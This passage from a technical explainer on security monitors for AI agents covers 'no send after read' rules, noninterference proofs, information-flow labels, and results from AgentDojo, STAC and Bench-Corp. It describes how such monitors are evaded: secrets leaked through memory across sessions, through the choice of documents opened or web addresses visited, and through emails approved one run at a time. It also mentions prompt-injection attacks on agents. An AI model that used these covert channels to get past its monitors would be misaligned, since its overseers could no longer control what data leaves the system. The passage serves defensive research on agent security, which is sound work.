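The histories are equal at the start, when each contains only the user's request. If they are equal at some step before *k*, the agent attempts the same action in both runs. That action isn't a read, so its result is public and the same in both runs, and the histories remain equal at the next step. So at step *k* the agent attempts the same read in both runs. It has sent the same emails in both up to that point, and the monitor stops it from sending anything afterwards. If X never reads, the argument covers every step, and the two runs are identical.

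The agent decides to read the file before it knows what the file contains, so the silence after the read begins at step *k* whatever the salary is. That silence reveals nothing about the salary either.

The rule is sufficient for noninterference but not necessary, since it also blocks harmless programs such as *Three*.

### How the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the two histories are equal at the start, but memory can make them differ. For example, the assistant might read the salary file on Monday and save the figure in its notes. On Tuesday the notes are part of its context, but the monitor's automaton has restarted in the state *closed*, so the assistant can email the salary without reading anything.

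*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes this problem in OpenClaw, a personal agent that serves several people through different messaging channels. Each person has a separate conversation, but every call to the model includes a shared memory. Health details from a private chat can therefore surface when a manager asks about scheduling. The remedy was to split the agent into four, each with its own memory, and to check every message between them.

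A monitor could instead stay in the state *opened* across sessions, but a single read would then permanently block the assistant from using email. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a more selective method, which gives each memory entry a label that persists after the session ends. Its labels mark data from untrusted sources, but labels for secrets could work the same way. Only sessions that load the salary entry would then be blocked from using email.

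The user's request can also contain secrets. If the owner writes "Ann earns $150,000, so email some landlords and find her a flat", the assistant has Ann's salary without having read a file.

The assumption about sends fails if the rule's author overlooks a way of sending. Schneider likewise warned that the rule has to cover every way of reading the file. For the office assistant, that includes opening a backup copy. An agent's final answer is easy to overlook because the agent produces it without calling a tool. In FORGE's tests on AgentDojo, the monitor checked tool calls but not final answers. One attack only had to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its answer. When the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, this was the only attack that took effect under either of the two policies tested.

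Some tools read and send in a single call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. A monitor that checks only earlier calls finds no read and allows the email. APPA, the paper's system for controlling what agents may do with data, first computes what the agent's restrictions would be after the call's own read, then checks the send against them. A monitor for "no send after read" can do the same by treating the call as a read followed by a send.

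Reads may be visible to outsiders. The first read reveals nothing about the salary, since it happens at the same step whatever the salary is, but later reads can depend on what the assistant learned. Suppose the assistant reads the salary and then opens one shared document if it is $50,000 and another if it is $150,000. A colleague who can see who last opened each document learns the salary, although the assistant has sent nothing. Similarly, the choice between two web addresses reveals one bit to whoever runs the sites, even if neither address contains private data. After a read, the monitor therefore has to treat every action that an outsider can observe as a send.

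Random sampling does less damage. A language model that picks its words at random may send different emails in two runs before it has read anything, so it fails the two-run definition. But let ω stand for all the random numbers the model draws during a run. Once ω is fixed, the agent is deterministic and the proof applies, so the emails *O* satisfy

O(X, ω) = O(Y, ω)

If the random numbers don't depend on the salary, averaging over ω gives each possible set of emails the same probability in both cases, so the agent satisfies probabilistic noninterference.

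### Four runs

The table compares the rule with noninterference. Noninterference does not apply to a single run, so the last column shows whether the assistant that produced the run would, without a monitor, send the same emails whatever the salary was.

| What the assistant does | Trace in this session | "No send after read" | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the salary file, then emails a lunch menu that doesn't depend on it | *read, send* | blocks the email | satisfied |
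| Reads the salary file, then emails a digit that depends on the salary | *read, send* | blocks the email | violated |
| Emails the lunch menu, then reads the salary file | *send, read* | allows both actions | satisfied |
| Emails a digit that depends on a salary remembered from an earlier session | *send* | allows the email | violated |

An email containing the lunch menu and an email containing the digit produce the same trace when sent after a read. Any rule that considers only the order of reading and sending must therefore block both emails or allow both.

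In the last row, the monitor has no record of where the remembered salary came from. If it records loading the memory as a *recall*, the trace becomes *recall, send*, and the owner can add the rule "no send after recall". That rule would also stop the assistant from sending a lunch menu after loading the same memory.

### Why long sessions end up blocked

Once the automaton for "no send after read" is in *opened*, it never returns to *closed*. Suppose each task has an independent 5% chance of requiring the salary file. The probability that the assistant can still send email after *n* tasks is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% after 20 tasks and 8% after 50. Starting a new session restores email, but the assistant loses its context.

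Finer labels delay the problem. APPA gives an agent's context a label (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read its contents and *t* is a level of trust. When new data with the label (*R′*, *t′*) enters the context, the label becomes

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

For example, suppose Ann and the owner may see Ann's salary, and Bob and the owner may see Bob's. Once the assistant has read both, only the owner may receive its emails, so it can no longer send Ann her own salary.

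Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no further read can unblock a send that the label forbids, because the label can only become more restrictive. In their system, the send can go ahead only if that particular call is approved, a trusted procedure cleans or relabels the data, or the sensitive reading was done in a separate branch from the start.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this effect, known as label creep, in groups of agents without using a language model. Each task was a random network of tool calls spread over several agents, and some calls needed the results of others. A sensitive call permanently marked the agent that made it, and the mark passed to any agent that received that agent's context. The study measured the share of calls that were sensitive or made by a marked agent, since a strict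 policy might block them.

The share of affected calls depended on how the agents were arranged. In the ideal arrangement, an agent communicates directly with those whose results it needs and with no others. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share was about five percentage points above the ideal when all messages went through a central coordinator, and about three points above it when the agents formed a ring. Agents that only pass messages along also pick up marks. The gap widened as tasks grew from four calls to 20.

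Spreading the work over more agents reduced the share of affected calls, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. However, if every agent can contact every other, the number of connections to monitor grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls affected, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that good design has to be combined with controlled exceptions. They measured how far marks spread, not how many tasks failed, and left tests with real agents for later.

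### What exceptions cost

A controlled exception is usually called declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as permission for specified releases of sensitive information, and points out that agents may be unable to finish legitimate tasks without it.

Suppose the owner lets the assistant send email after a read, but only to people in the address book. *Leak* can now read the salary and email "3" or "4" to a colleague listed there. The monitor allows either email, and the colleague learns the salary. The proof fails because it assumed that neither run sends anything after step *k*.

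Approvals invalidate the proof for the same reason. An owner asked to approve an email containing "3" has no reason for alarm, because it looks like an ordinary meeting time. The leak is evident only by comparison with the other run, in which the assistant would have asked to send "4". Like a monitor, a person who reviews one run at a time can't make that comparison.

The proof still holds if the rule exempts emails to people who are allowed to know the secret. If the assistant may email payroll staff after a read, and payroll staff may see every salary, those emails are not public outputs, and everyone else still receives nothing after the read. An address book is a poor basis for this exemption, because it lists people the owner knows, whether or not they may see salaries.

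APPA ties each approval to the exact text and recipient of one call, so the agent can't reuse it. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the log contains a matching approval for every send that breaks the label rules. They describe the guarantee as authorised and audited release, "not general noninterference".

An agent in APPA can also start a temporary branch that reads the sensitive file and returns only an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The agent then discards the branch, so the file never enters its main context. This limits how much the answer can reveal. If each answer has *b* possible values, *n* answers carry at most

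n · log₂ b

bits. Even so, a single yes or no distinguishes a salary of $50,000 from one of $150,000, and eight such answers are enough to identify any salary up to $200,000 to the nearest thousand. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore leave it to whoever deploys the system to decide whether the answer may carry a less restrictive label than the file.

These exceptions let agents complete many more runs in Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios designed to test accumulating labels and ways to recover from them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full version of APPA completed 88% of runs. This fell to 56.5% without the temporary branches and to 35% without the remedies that APPA offers after a refusal. No attack succeeded against any of these versions. Since the scenarios were designed to need such remedies, the results don't show how often ordinary office work would need them.

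FORGE's tests on AgentDojo support the same conclusion. Under FIDES's label rules, the monitor refused at least one action in 287 of 485 harmless runs, and the agent completed the task in only 10 of those 287. Under the more permissive policy, which checks each action separately, the monitor refused at least one action in 151 runs, and the agent completed the task in 36 of them.

### Replaying recorded attacks

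Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how often ordering rules with an approval exception would flag real attacks and harmless work. They fed runs recorded in earlier benchmarks to MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic, and did not run any agents themselves.

Five general rules required an earlier approval for risky actions: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device or system. In past-time temporal logic, the rule for sending data out has the form

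**G** ∀a. (export(a) → **P** approved(a))

A program sorted tool calls into these categories by searching their names for words such as "delete" and "transfer".

The main test used AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o without any defence. Attacks succeeded in 1,931 of the 6,680 runs under attack, and the rules flagged 1,354 of those successes (70.1%). The rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In 52.4% of the successful attacks, the agent broke a rule before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, it first broke a rule at that call, when a monitor could still have blocked the call.

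If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, these rates would produce about 41 false alarms for every real one. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for automatic blocking. Flagged harmless runs are only a proxy for lost usefulness, because nobody reran the tasks with the monitor in place.

The results varied widely between AgentDojo's four areas of work.

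| Area | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack messaging | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, attackers want the agent to move money, but so do legitimate users. The rules could separate the two only by looking for an approval, and the AgentDojo recordings contain none. Each run has a single message from the user, who states the task at the start, so the user has no opportunity to approve an action that the agent proposes later. With approved(*a*) always false, the rule for sending data out reduces to

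**G** ∀a. ¬export(a)

which forbids every such action. What looks like a rule about order has become a check on the type of tool, and a list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts.

STAC contains 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. The rules flagged the final call in 347 of them (71.8%). STAC has no harmless runs for comparison. Approvals are also nearly absent, and a search of the users' messages found language granting permission in 39 cases but before the harmful step in only three.

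Approvals are common in some other recordings. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer talks with the agent throughout, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench doesn't include attacks, so we can't use it to measure how many the rules would catch. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that future attack benchmarks give users a chance to approve actions and record when they do.

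A rule can be more precise if it uses the details of earlier calls. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears among the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account that appears only in the attacker's email. The types of call are identical, but the following rule tells the runs apart:

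**G** ∀p. (transfer(p) → **P** known_payee(p))

A similar rule for office work flags an email only if the recipient has not already appeared in the user's calendar, contacts or similar records. The table compares each of these rules with the general rule it replaces.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
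| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any outgoing data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, compared with 11 for the general rule, but it missed about nine percentage points more of the attacks. The exact rates are uncertain with so few harmless runs, but the payee rule clearly flags fewer of them. Across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, it cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged. Rules that rely on the contents of a trace need those contents to be trustworthy.

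Neither rule tests for noninterference. A payment to a known supplier can reveal a secret through its amount, and an email to a known colleague can reveal one through its wording. Rules of this kind also miss most harm that lies in the text itself. R-Judge is a collection of 571 agent records in which many of the dangers are of this type, such as unsafe advice or disclosed private details. The general rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones.

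The AgentDojo figures come from recorded runs of GPT-4o, and newer models resist these attacks much better. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it tested resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even without policy enforcement, and Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation for the same reason. With such models, a monitor on AgentDojo would have no successful attacks to catch but could still interrupt harmless work. Other attacks still succeed against newer models, three of which carried out the attacker's goal in 30% to 39.5% of runs on Bench-Corp with permissive policies.
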